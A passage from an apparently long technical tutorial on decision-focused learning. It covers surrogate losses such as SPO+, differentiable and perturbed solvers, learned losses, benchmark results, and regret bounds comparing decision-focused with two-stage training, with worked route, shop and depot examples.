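The loss reaches zero when $d$ is 1 minute, half the true gap of 2. In general, the loss is zero when the model predicts at least half the true gap between the best decision and every alternative. This half-gap is a margin, and the formula has the same shape as the hinge loss that support vector machines use to keep examples away from the boundary between classes. The margin also rules out the all-zero prediction, which has a gap of 0 and a loss of 2.

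*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) compares SPO+ with a contrastive loss that has no margin. The gradient of the contrastive loss, $w^*(c) - w^*(\hat c)$, becomes zero as soon as the solver makes the right choice. In the paper's example, a solver picks the more valuable of two items, worth 5 and 10. Training on the contrastive loss can stop at predictions of 8 and 8.01, where a slight error on new data could reverse the choice. Training on SPO+ continues until the predictions are at least 2.5 apart. In experiments with an ordinary solver, training on the contrastive loss led to significantly higher regret on new examples than training on SPO+.

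### Smoothing the solver

Other methods keep regret as the loss and change the solver. If the objective is curved rather than linear, the best decision usually shifts gradually as the predictions change. This decision satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that describe how the objective and the constraints balance. Differentiating these equations produces a linear system, whose solution gives the rate at which the decision changes with each predicted cost. OptNet (Amos and Kolter, 2017) does this for quadratic problems, and a later tool, CvxpyLayers, does it for convex problems more broadly.

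Linear problems have no curvature, so Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe add a quadratic term during training. The solver then minimizes $\hat c^\top w + \mu \lVert w \rVert^2$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the smoothing. If decisions must be whole numbers, the training version also allows fractions. After training, the developer goes back to the original problem.

With two routes, the smoothed solver can divide the traffic between them. The share that takes route A is

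$$p = \frac12 + \frac{\hat c_B - \hat c_A}{4\mu}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For the prediction (13, 12) and $\mu = 1$, a quarter of the traffic takes A, and the average regret is 1.5 minutes. Raising the prediction for B by 0.1 moves another 2.5% of the traffic to A and lowers the regret by 0.05, so gradient descent now has a slope to follow.

But with $\mu = 0.25$, the formula gives a share of $-\tfrac12$, which the cutoff raises to 0. All the traffic takes B, so a small change in the predictions has no effect and the gradient is zero again. If $\mu$ is very large, the smoothed decision is a poor approximation of the real one. At $\mu = 10$, the share is 47.5%, and it stays near one half for almost any plausible prediction.

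Mandi and colleagues show that the flat regions persist in larger problems. They simulated choosing the best of 5 to 100 items. The items' true and predicted values were the same whole numbers in different random orders. Whenever $\mu$ was below 1, the gradient of the regret was zero, because the smoothed solver made the same choices as the original one. This is a practical problem because developers usually keep $\mu$ small so that the smoothing does not overwhelm the real objective.

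They propose training on a surrogate even when a differentiable solver makes it possible to minimize regret directly. With SPO+, the gradient includes the term $w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)$, which does not vanish in the flat regions. With the contrastive loss, it includes $w^*(c) - w^*(\hat c)$. They tested this on shortest paths, on knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a capacity), and on deciding which facilities to open and which customers each should serve. Both surrogates consistently gave lower regret on new examples than training on regret itself, whether the solver was CvxpyLayers or a faster approximate one called DYS-Net. The contrastive loss had done badly with an ordinary solver but did best with these differentiable ones. Near a tie, the smoothed solver is sensitive to small changes in the predictions, and this sensitivity pushes the predictions away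 from the boundary, which the contrastive loss does not do on its own.

### Perturbing the costs

A developer can also leave the solver unchanged and run it on altered costs. The standard survey describes a method by Pogančić and colleagues that needs only two runs. The solver first finds the decision for the predicted costs $\hat c$, then the decision for $\hat c + \delta c$, which is the prediction shifted partway toward the true costs. The second decision minus the first serves as the gradient.

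For the prediction (13, 12) and $\delta = 1$, the shifted costs are (23, 24). The solver switches from B to A, and the difference, $(1, -1)$, points in the right direction. With $\delta = 0.25$, the shifted costs are (15.5, 15), so the solver still chooses B and the gradient is zero. The method therefore gives a nonzero gradient only when the shift is large enough to move the costs into another cone.

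A method by Berthet and colleagues avoids relying on a single shift. It solves the problem many times, each time with new random noise added to the predicted costs, and averages the decisions. The average changes smoothly with the prediction, because the chance of landing in each cone changes smoothly. The method is paired with the Fenchel–Young loss, whose gradient is the best decision minus the average one. If the noise on each predicted time is normal with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the prediction (13, 12) leads to route A in 24% of the runs, and the gradient is $(0.76, -0.76)$. For (11.5, 12) the share is 64% and the gradient is $(0.36, -0.36)$. Like SPO+, this loss keeps adjusting the prediction after the decision is right, and the adjustments shrink as the gap between the predicted times widens.

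Score-function estimates also use noise, but they need only the regret of each noisy prediction and no other information about the decision. Let $\varepsilon$ be a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Then

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Regret}(\hat c + \sigma\varepsilon,\, c)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Regret}(\hat c + \sigma\varepsilon,\, c)\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right]$$

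The computer draws noise, measures the resulting regret and moves the prediction away from the draws that led to high regret. In the two-route example, again with noise of 1 minute, the expected regret of the prediction (13, 12) is 1.52 minutes and its exact gradient is $(0.44, -0.44)$. Reinforcement learning uses the same identity to train policies. The identity works for any objective and any solver because its right-hand side doesn't require differentiating the regret. However, individual draws vary a lot, so a reliable estimate can take many runs of the solver. Reducing $\sigma$ brings the smoothed problem closer to the real one but makes the estimate noisier.

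### Learning the loss

These methods all run a solver throughout training. In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) run it only before training the predictor. For each training example, they add random noise to the true values to create several thousand possible predictions, solve the problem for each one and record the quality of the decision. They then fit a simple function to each example's results and use these functions as the loss when training the predictor. They call this a locally optimized decision loss, or LODL, because each function is fitted only near its example's true values.

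The simplest version of the loss is squared error with a separate weight for each predicted value, so that errors on items close to being chosen can count for more than errors on items nobody would choose. A quadratic version adds terms for pairs of errors, which matter when several errors combine in the same decision. "Directed" versions weight overestimates and underestimates differently, because underestimating the value of the best item can change the choice, while overestimating it does not.

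Shah and colleagues tested these losses on three tasks. The scores below run from 0 for random predictions to 1 for perfect ones.

| Training loss | Choosing 1 of 50 resources | Choosing websites for ads | Stock portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Smoothed decision loss | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| LODL, weighted | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LODL, directed weighted | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
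| LODL, quadratic | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| LODL, directed quadratic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

In the resource task, a linear model has to predict values that follow a cubic curve. Fitting it by squared error leads to choices far worse than random, and only the losses that treat overestimates and underestimates differently correct this. In the advertising task, the quadratic terms matter more. In the portfolio task, the objective is already curved, so regret has a gradient without smoothing, and the learned losses did not beat training directly on regret. The directed quadratic loss did well on all three tasks, but a developer who picked the wrong form of loss might get no better results than with squared error.

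A learned loss is a predictive model, and it can be inaccurate where accuracy matters. On the advertising task, Shah and colleagues measured how closely each learned loss matched the true decision loss. Near the true values, where they had fitted the losses, all of them matched about equally well, and the one with the smallest error led to the worst decisions. The error on the trained model's own predictions was a much better guide, and it fell steadily as decision quality rose. The fitting data covered those predictions poorly because the researchers had to choose the random noise before they knew what errors the model would make.

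### Regret gradients as filtered prediction errors

All these methods produce a direction in which to change the predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows that, for curved problems, this direction has a simple relation to ordinary squared error.

Suppose the solver minimizes $\phi(w) + \hat c^\top w$, where $\phi$ is a known, strictly convex function, subject to linear constraints. Some constraints are active, meaning that they hold exactly at the chosen decision and so limit how it can move. Let the rows of the matrix $J$ be these constraints, let $b$ hold their limits and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\phi$. At the optimum,

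$$\nabla\phi(w^*) + \hat c + J^\top y = 0, \qquad Jw^* = b$$

where $y$ holds the multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint binds. Differentiating these equations shows that a small change $d\hat c$ in the predicted costs moves the decision by $-P\,d\hat c$, with

$$P = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top (JH^{-1}J^\top)^{-1} JH^{-1}$$

This matrix has the property that $PJ^\top = 0$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the regret is $-P\,(\nabla\phi(w^*) + c)$. Substituting $-\hat c - J^\top y$ for $\nabla\phi(w^*)$ makes the multipliers drop out, which leaves

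$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{Regret} = P\,(\hat c - c)$$

The gradient of half the squared error is $\hat c - c$. The regret gradient is this vector with two changes. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ enlarges errors in directions where the objective is flat and the decision moves easily. The rest of $P$ removes the part of the error that pushes only against active constraints and so cannot move the decision.

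In the two-route example with $\mu = 1$, the active constraint is that the two traffic shares add up to 1. The prediction (13, 12) has an error of $(3, 0)$. This error is the sum of $(1.5, 1.5)$, which raises both predictions equally, and $(1.5, -1.5)$, which changes the difference between them. Only the second part can affect the choice. If the smoothing term counts as part of the true cost, dividing the second part by 2 for the curvature gives a regret gradient of $(0.75, -0.75)$.

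The formula requires curvature and holds only while the set of active constraints stays the same. Linear problems have no curvature, so Lee and colleagues smooth them with a quadratic term. This brings back the flat regions, because $P$ is zero when the smoothed decision sits at a corner and the active constraints block every direction. Their method, PEAR, can strengthen weak gradients by adding back some of the part that the projection removed, which turns the update partly back toward the squared-error gradient. The added part is proportional to the length of the regret gradient, so it cannot restore a gradient that is exactly zero. PEAR's results on linear problems therefore reflect the smoothing and possibly some of the squared-error gradient, as well as the theorem.

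### The original experiments

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on a grid of 25 intersections joined by 40 roads. The task was to travel from the northwest corner to the southeast corner, moving only south or east, which allows 70 paths. The models predicted the cost of every road from five random features. Elmachtoub and Grigas generated each road's true cost by taking a weighted sum of the features, adding 3, raising the result to a chosen power, adding 1 and, in some runs, randomly changing the result by up to 50%.

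The power, or degree, controls how badly a linear model is misspecified. At degree 1 the true relationship is linear. If the sum raised to that power goes from 3 to 4, the road's cost rises by 25% at degree 1 but becomes about ten times as high at degree 8. The experiments used degrees from 1 to 8 and training sets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, with 50 repetitions of each combination and 10,000 test examples. Three of the models were linear and differed only in whether their training loss was SPO+, squared error or absolute error. The fourth was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn curved relationships.

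At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models performed about equally, and squared error was slightly ahead when the data were noisy. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that SPO+ may overfit small, noisy datasets. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. The random forest caught up with SPO+ only when trained on 5,000 examples, and with 100 it was almost always the worst of the four. With 1,000 examples at degrees 6 and 8, it beat squared error and matched absolute error but was still far behind SPO+. Absolute error, which is less sensitive to very high costs, did better than squared error, so part of squared error's weakness came from a few such costs dominating the fit. A more robust accuracy loss can therefore provide some of the apparent benefit of training on decisions.

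A second experiment, on portfolios of 50 assets with simulated returns, showed a similar pattern, but SPO+ had an advantage only at higher degrees.

### Later benchmarks

The grid has become a standard test. Lee and colleagues ran it with 1,000 training examples and linear models, alongside a knapsack problem with 100 items. The table gives total regret on new examples as a percentage of the best achievable total, averaged over five runs.

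| Method | Paths, degree 2 | Paths, degree 4 | Paths, degree 8 | Paths, degree 8, 50% noise | Knapsack, degree 8, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14 | 1.97 | 15.43 | 20.69 | 2.33 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 0.76 | 4.40 | 10.49 | 0.81 |
| Random perturbation | 0.18 | 0.95 | 5.24 | 10.44 | 1.09 |
| Two-run perturbation | 0.51 | 2.13 | 14.83 | 19.09 | 1.23 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 0.85 | 6.19 | 12.46 | 1.43 |
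| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.77 | 4.25 | 10.38 | 0.49 |

LAVA (2026) avoids running the solver during training by comparing the best decision with neighboring corners of the feasible set. At degree 2, squared error loses almost nothing, so the choice of loss hardly matters. At degree 8, SPO+ and PEAR cut regret by more than two-thirds. With heavy noise, they cut it by only half, because no loss can remove the regret that comes from unpredictable costs. The two-run perturbation method barely improves on squared error in the path problem, so training on decisions does not always help much.

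On the path problem, PEAR's lead over SPO+ is too small to mean much. At degree 8 the difference is 0.16 percentage points, while SPO+'s results had a standard deviation of 1.5 across runs. PEAR trained faster than SPO+, in 24 to 38 seconds against 42 to 49, but training with squared error took less than 10.

PEAR's lead on the knapsack problem is larger but harder to interpret. At every degree in the tests without noise, SPO+ reached the ten-minute limit before it finished training. PEAR trained on an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of items. The standard survey reports earlier experiments in which SPO+ trained much faster on such relaxed problems, with no significant difference in regret. A longer time limit or a relaxed problem might therefore have narrowed the gap.

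Mandi and colleagues compared methods on larger problems, with grids of up to 20 by 20, knapsacks of up to 500 items and facility problems with up to 250 customers. SPO+ with a relaxed solver had the lowest regret on path problems, random perturbation had the lowest on knapsacks, and the contrastive loss with DYS-Net had the lowest on facility problems. The contrastive method came second on the other two tasks, but it trained in a third of the time SPO+ took on paths and about a fifth of the time random perturbation took on knapsacks.

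Most of these benchmarks generate costs with a formula like Elmachtoub and Grigas's and use linear models that cannot represent it, which favors training on decisions. Results on financial data are more modest. Lee and colleagues built portfolios of large American companies using data from 2010 to 2024. Normalized regret was 90.8% with squared error, about 87.5% with two existing differentiable solvers and 85.4% with PEAR, but the results of the three decision-focused methods varied by about 7 points between runs. PEAR's average annual return was 59%, against 38% for squared error, with a standard deviation of 19 points. In Shah and colleagues' portfolio task, which also used real stock data, training on decisions raised the score only from 0.32 to 0.35. Most of the regret relative to perfect foresight remains with either type of loss.

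## What regret bounds guarantee and when decision training does worse

Benchmarks show how a method did on particular problems. A developer also needs to know whether low regret on the training data will carry over to new examples, and whether lowering a surrogate loss will lower the regret. A generalization bound limits how far results on new examples can differ from results on the training data. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the regret, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any relationship. Calibration, the quantitative version of consistency, limits how much avoidable regret can remain when the surrogate loss is close to its minimum.

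### From training data to new examples

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove a generalization bound for problems with linear costs. With $n$ training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, every decision rule in a class satisfies

$$\left|\,\text{average training cost} - \text{expected cost}\,\right| \;\le\; C B \sqrt{\frac{\eta\,\log(K+1)\,\log(5/\delta)}{n}}$$

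Here $K$ is the number of corners of the feasible set, $B$ is an upper limit on the length of a decision vector, $\eta$ measures how flexible the class of rules is, and $C$ is a fixed constant. The costs are scaled so that no cost vector is longer than 1. For a linear model, $\eta$ is at most the number of costs times the number of features, or 200 for a grid with 40 roads and five features. $K$ has little effect on the bound, since doubling the number of possible paths from 70 to 140 raises it by only 8%. Halving the bound takes four times as much data.

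The rule with the lowest training loss is therefore within twice this bound of the best rule in the class. But if the model is too simple, even the best rule in the class may be poor.

Some regret is also unavoidable. Suppose route A always takes 10 minutes, while route B takes 7 or 17 with equal probability, for reasons the features do not capture. Route B averages 12 minutes, so A is the better choice, but a driver who takes A still loses 3 minutes whenever B would have taken 7. The average regret is 1.5 minutes for always taking A and 3.5 for always taking B. The 2-minute difference is the avoidable part of B's regret, and it equals the gap between the two average times. Liu's tutorial proves that, in general, the avoidable part of the expected regret equals the regret computed with the average costs in place of the actual ones. The guarantees below concern this avoidable part, which researchers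 call excess regret.

### When SPO+ leads to the right decision

Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that the SPO+ loss is consistent under conditions restated in Liu and Grigas (2021), *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*. For any given features, the costs must have a continuous distribution over all possible cost vectors. The distribution must be symmetric about its mean, so that costs are as likely to fall a given amount below the average as above it. There must also be a single best decision under the average costs, and the feasible set must have a nonempty interior. Under these conditions, the average costs are the only prediction that minimizes the expected SPO+ loss, and they also minimize expected regret.

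Travel times often break the symmetry condition, because a traffic jam can add far more time than a clear road saves. Suppose route B takes 9 minutes on 60% of days and 20 minutes on the rest, while A still takes 10. Route B averages 13.4 minutes, so the driver should take A. If $d$ is the predicted time of B minus that of A, the SPO+ loss is $\max(0,\,1+2d)$ on days when B takes 9 minutes and $\max(0,\,10-2d)$ on days when it takes 20.

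| Predicted gap $d$ | Route chosen | Average minutes | Expected SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | B | 13.4 | 4.40 |
| 0.5 | A | 10 | 4.80 |
| 3.4 (the true average gap) | A | 10 | 5.96 |

The loss is lowest at a gap of −0.5, which sends the driver on the route that is slower on average. No amount of data corrects this, and neither does adding a little random noise to make the distribution continuous. With two routes, minimizing the expected SPO+ loss favors whichever route is faster on most days, no matter how long its delays are on the other days. Training on squared error would send the driver on A, provided the model is flexible enough to predict the average.

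Continuity matters for a different reason. In the earlier example, where B takes 7 or 17 minutes, the distribution is symmetric but has only two values. For any predicted gap between −1.5 and 3.5, the expected SPO+ loss is

$$\tfrac12(7-2d)+\tfrac12(3+2d) = 5$$

A gap of −1, which leads to the wrong route, therefore has the same loss as the true average gap of 2, so training could stop at either.

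### How close to the minimum is close enough

If B's times also vary around 7 and 17 with normal noise of 1 minute, the distribution is continuous and symmetric, so the consistency theorem applies and the true average gap is the only minimizer. But the loss is still almost flat. A predicted gap just below zero adds 2 minutes to the average trip but raises the expected SPO+ loss by only about 0.003 minutes, from a minimum of about 5. With a realistic amount of data, a developer could not reliably distinguish this prediction from the true average gap. Liu and Grigas use a similar example to show that continuity and symmetry alone are not enough for a calibration guarantee.

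They therefore require more of the distribution. Its density must be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density with the same mean, which prevents the costs from clustering around a few values. They also cap the standard deviation of this normal density at $M$ and limit the size of the average costs relative to it. If the feasible set is a polyhedron, meaning that it has flat sides and corners, then any prediction with excess regret of at least $\varepsilon$ satisfies

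$$\text{excess SPO+ loss} \;\ge\; k \,\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{D M},\; \varepsilon\right\}$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the feasible set and $k$ depends on its shape and on the distribution. When $\varepsilon$ is small, halving the guaranteed regret means getting four times closer to the minimum SPO+ loss. Under standard limits on the flexibility of the model, the excess SPO+ loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound on excess regret shrinks in proportion to $1/n^{1/4}$.

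The guarantee is better for feasible sets with smoothly curved boundaries, such as a ball or the set of portfolios that meet a minimum level of diversification. Liu and Grigas prove this for sets of the form $\{w : g(w) \le r\}$, where $g$ is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below a positive level. The best decision then shifts gradually as the costs change, instead of jumping between corners, and a small shift adds little regret. If the cost distribution also has the right symmetry and is not too spread out relative to its mean, excess regret is at most a constant times the excess SPO+ loss, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

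| Feasible set | Bound on excess regret | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron | proportional to $1/n^{1/4}$ | 16 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| Strongly convex | proportional to $1/n^{1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |

These are upper limits, so regret may fall faster in practice. The constants can also be extreme. For a polyhedron in $d$ dimensions whose narrowest width is $W$, $k$ includes the factor $(1+2\sqrt3\,D/W)^{1-d}$, which is about $2\times10^{-10}$ for ten separate yes-or-no choices. The bound therefore describes how regret falls as data accumulate, but a developer cannot use it to determine how many examples are enough.

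Squared error has a simpler guarantee, which Liu and Grigas attribute to Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan. The excess regret is at most $D$ times the square root of the excess squared error, and this bound does not require symmetry. Hu and colleagues had already obtained a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for two-stage training on polyhedra, and Liu and Grigas leave open whether SPO+ can match it. Their rates for SPO+ also assume that the model can represent the true average costs. This is a serious limitation, because the main argument for training on decisions is that real models are misspecified.

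### Why two-stage training can learn faster

Hu and colleagues show that two-stage training can do better than decision-focused learning when the model is well specified. Their general bounds are about the same for both methods, roughly $1/\sqrt n$. Those bounds cover even problems in which nearly every example is close to a tie between decisions, but near-ties are usually limited in any one problem. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in average cost between the best decision and the next best corner of the feasible set. Hu and colleagues assume that the probability that $\Delta(x)$ lies between 0 and $t$ is at most proportional to $t^a$, where a larger $a$ means fewer near-ties. If the true model is linear, $a$ is typically 1.

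The table shows the resulting rates, leaving out constants and logarithms. The decision-focused column is for minimizing regret itself, not a surrogate.

| Exponent $a$ | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret | Extra data to cut regret tenfold, two-stage | Extra data, decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | 100 times |
| 1 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 10 times | 32 times |
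| 2 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | 4.6 times | 22 times |

A one-dimensional example shows where the difference comes from. A feature $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the cost is $x$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model predicts a cost of $x-\theta$ and must learn $\theta$, whose true value is 0. The solver chooses a decision $z$ between −1 and 1 to minimize the predicted cost times $z$, so it picks $z=1$ when $x$ is at most $\theta$ and $z=-1$ otherwise. The expected excess regret is $\theta^2/2$.

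Suppose one training example has $x=0.8$ and a cost of 0.7. Under squared error, this is evidence that $\theta$ is about 0.1, and averaging such estimates over $n$ examples gives an expected regret of $\sigma^2/2n$. Under the decision loss, the example has the same loss for every $\theta$ below 0.8, so it suggests only that the switching point is below 0.8. Every example helps two-stage training locate the switching point, while decision-focused learning depends mainly on examples near it and cannot distinguish between values of $\theta$ that fall between two neighboring values of $x$ in the data.

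Hu and colleagues simulated this with noise of standard deviation 1, using 32 to 2,048 training examples and 500 repetitions. Regret fell in proportion to $n^{-1.02}$ for two-stage training and $n^{-0.669}$ for decision-focused training, almost exactly as the theory predicts for $a=1$. Without noise, two-stage training recovers $\theta$ exactly, but decision-focused training still has regret proportional to $1/n^2$. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat the decision-focused rate using only the assumption that the class of decision rules contains the best one. Two-stage training does better because it also uses the assumption that the model's formula for costs is correct.

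### The same comparison for nonlinear costs

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for smooth, nonlinear costs. The paper's model describes a whole probability distribution with parameters $\theta$. Two-stage training chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which is maximum likelihood. Decision-focused training chooses the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the training data.

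If the model is well specified, regret near the true parameters $\theta_0$ is approximately

$$\text{Regret} \approx \tfrac12\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises as the parameters move away from $\theta_0$. Errors in the parameters are the only source of regret, so the method that estimates them most precisely does best. With enough data, maximum likelihood reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the classical limit on how precise such estimates can be. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that two-stage training is then at least as likely as decision-focused training to keep regret below any chosen level. Regret falls as $1/n$ for both methods, so the advantage is a constant factor, not a faster rate.

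We can calculate that factor for a shop that loses a dollar for every unit it orders above or below demand. The best order is the median of demand. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1, so its median equals its mean. Two-stage training estimates the mean by averaging $n$ past observations of demand. Decision-focused training picks the order that would have cost least over those observations, which is their median. The sample median has a variance about 57% higher than the sample mean, so the average regret is about $0.63/n$ with decision-focused training and $0.40/n$ with two-stage training.

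If demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the normal model is wrong, and the comparison reverses. Two-stage training still leads the shop to order the mean, 1, rather than the median, 0.69. This adds 0.043 to the average cost, however much data the shop collects. The regret of decision-focused training falls toward zero, at about $0.5/n$.

### How misspecification reverses the order

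The exponential case is the standard reply to the results that favor two-stage training. Liu's example of two routes has the same structure, with the least-squares line putting the change of route at a feature value near 4 instead of near 1. More data bring the line closer to the best straight-line fit, but that fit also puts the change in the wrong place. If the feature is spread evenly from 0 to 8, three cases in eight lie between 1 and 4, and two-stage training chooses the wrong route in all of them. Observations far from the correct switching point help a correct model find it, but they pull this line away from it. Decision-focused training gives them little weight because the choice of route there is already clear.

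Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, the regret of two-stage training converges to a level at least as high as that of decision-focused training. But their theory treats a model as either exactly right or wrong, so the slightest misspecification can change which method it predicts will do better. Since almost every real model is at least slightly wrong, the theory would seem to favor decision-focused training in almost every real case.

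Two later papers show that the amount of misspecification matters. One of them, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), explains that ordinary generalization bounds cannot show which method does better, because they hold for every model in the class and so apply equally to the models that both methods choose. The paper instead directly compares how likely each method is to have large regret when trained on a finite number of examples. Decision-focused training does better when the model is far enough from the truth, but two-stage training can still do better when the model is only slightly wrong.

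Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the size of the misspecification with the random error from limited data, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If the misspecification is much smaller than this error, two-stage training has the lowest regret. If it is much larger, two-stage training has the highest. When the two are about the same size, two-stage training has more bias and less variance than decision-focused training, and either can have lower regret. The paper also includes sample average approximation, which uses no predictive model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost in past data. This method does best under severe misspecification and worst when the model is nearly right, but it is hard to apply when decisions must depend on features.

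In the shop example with normal demand, random error adds about $0.23/n$ more regret under decision-focused training than under two-stage training. Suppose demand differs slightly from normal, so that two-stage training has a permanent extra regret of 0.001, and the random errors stay about the same. Decision-focused training then does better with more than about 230 examples. If the permanent extra regret is only 0.0001, it needs more than about 2,300.

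Lan and colleagues show that misspecification has a negligible effect on decisions, compared with random error, if the true distribution differs from the model in a way that a small change in the model's parameters would reproduce. A developer who finds that a model is wrong therefore also needs to know whether the error affects the decision.

### Using a more flexible model

A developer can also respond to misspecification by choosing a more flexible model and continuing to train it for accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested this on a grid of 40 roads whose costs were a fifth-degree polynomial of five features. They compared squared error with SPO+ on up to 1,000 training examples, averaging over 50 repetitions, with three kinds of model:

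- With a linear model that included all the right polynomial terms, squared error gave lower regret.
- With a linear model that used only the five raw features, SPO+ gave lower regret, although the regret could still be high.
- With a kernel model, which can fit a wide range of curves, squared error did almost as well as with the correct polynomial, and SPO+ did worse.

The kernel result supports using a flexible model, but part of the gap may reflect incomplete training. Training the kernel model on SPO+ was so slow that the researchers switched to stochastic gradient descent, an approximate method, when there were more than 500 examples.

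Two-stage training with a flexible model did less well in other experiments. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's tests, the random forest needed 5,000 examples to match SPO+. Liu and Grigas trained neural networks with 256 hidden neurons to choose portfolios of 50 simulated assets, subject to a diversification requirement. When returns depended on the features in a strongly nonlinear way, training on regret itself did best, and SPO+ did better than squared or absolute error. A more flexible model helps two-stage training only if there are enough data to fit it well in the cases that affect decisions.

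### When accurate averages lead to bad decisions

With linear costs, the best decision depends only on the average costs. In other problems, predicting every average perfectly can still lead to a bad decision, so more data or a more flexible model won't help if the model predicts only averages.

Nonlinear costs are one cause. Suppose a shop pays 2 dollars for each unit it orders and loses 10 dollars for each unit of demand it cannot meet, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the shop orders the average demand, 50 units, its expected cost is 225 dollars. The best order is 80 units, the 80th percentile of demand, with an expected cost of 180 dollars. Decision-focused training would learn to predict 80, even though that is a poor estimate of average demand. Two-stage training would also find the best order if the model predicted the full distribution of demand, or the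 80th percentile, instead of the average.

Uncertain constraints cause similar trouble. If a hospital has either 80 or 120 free beds with equal probability, a plan that uses the average of 100 fails half the time. The shop's problem can also take this form, with demand as an uncertain upper limit on sales. For a single product, one well-chosen number is enough to find the best order. But Liu describes counterexamples with several products in which no single prediction of demand leads to the best decision. Decision-focused training can't fix this if the model predicts only one value per product, because the solver needs a distribution.

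*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studies a less obvious cause, which arises when the solver multiplies two uncertain quantities. A delivery company might choose a depot based on travel time multiplied by the number of orders. Suppose half of all days are rainy, and rain raises both.

| | Dry day | Rainy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 10 | 30 | 20 |
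| Minutes per order from depot 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Minutes per order from depot 2 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Total minutes from depot 1 | 100 | 900 | 500 |
| Total minutes from depot 2 | 220 | 660 | 440 |

If the company predicts each average perfectly but ignores the weather, it estimates a total of $20\times20=400$ minutes for depot 1 and $20\times22=440$ for depot 2. It chooses depot 1, which actually takes 500 minutes on average. The estimate is too low because the slow trips happen on the busy days. Decision-focused training can correct the choice by raising the predicted time for depot 1 above 22 minutes, although the true average is 20.

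Cameron and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse two-stage training can be in such problems. Their construction uses pairs of quantities that are never both nonzero. If each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, their product is always 0, but multiplying their averages gives 0.25. A solver that takes 0.25 as the cost of an option will choose an alternative that costs 0.2, although the first option costs nothing. With 100 such choices and an unavoidable cost of 1, the total cost is 21 instead of 1, and the ratio grows with the number of choices.

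They also prove that two-stage training is optimal in this setting if the solver combines the predicted quantities linearly, or if it multiplies them and they are independent given the features. In the depot example, adding weather as a feature would solve the problem, because orders and travel times depend only on the weather.

A simulation of this effect used 20 customers and 20 possible sites for one depot. A hidden factor such as weather linked demand to travel time for half the sites. With no correlation, two-stage and decision-focused training performed equally well. As the correlation became more positive, two-stage training did worse because it underestimated the cost of the affected sites and tended to choose them. With negative correlation, it badly overestimated their cost but usually still chose the right site.

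Another method in the simulation averaged the product of demand and travel time directly in the training data. It matched decision-focused training at every level of correlation without using a decision loss, so the advantage over two-stage training came from predicting the quantity the solver needed. If a developer can identify that quantity and has data on it, an ordinary accuracy loss may be enough.

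Cameron and colleagues found no public data to test the effect in a real application. They found published systems for bus routes, ride-sharing and supply chains that multiply demand by travel time or cost without accounting for weather or season. These systems might have the same problem, but without the underlying data nobody can tell whether the correlations are strong enough to change their decisions.

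## Decision-trained predictions outside their own solver

In the depot example, decision-focused training corrects the choice by making the model predict more than 22 minutes per order for a depot where the true average is 20. The solver then picks the right depot, but a dispatcher who used the prediction to tell customers when to expect a delivery would give them the wrong time. This raises the question of what a decision-trained prediction means, and whether it still works when the decision problem changes.

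### What the numbers mean

Elmachtoub and Grigas plot the fitted lines for their example of two roads and 20 observations. The least-squares lines stay close to the data but cross far from the point where the better road changes. The lines with zero regret cross almost exactly at that point but lie far from the data. They describe these as "better" wrong predictions, which lead the solver to near-optimal decisions.

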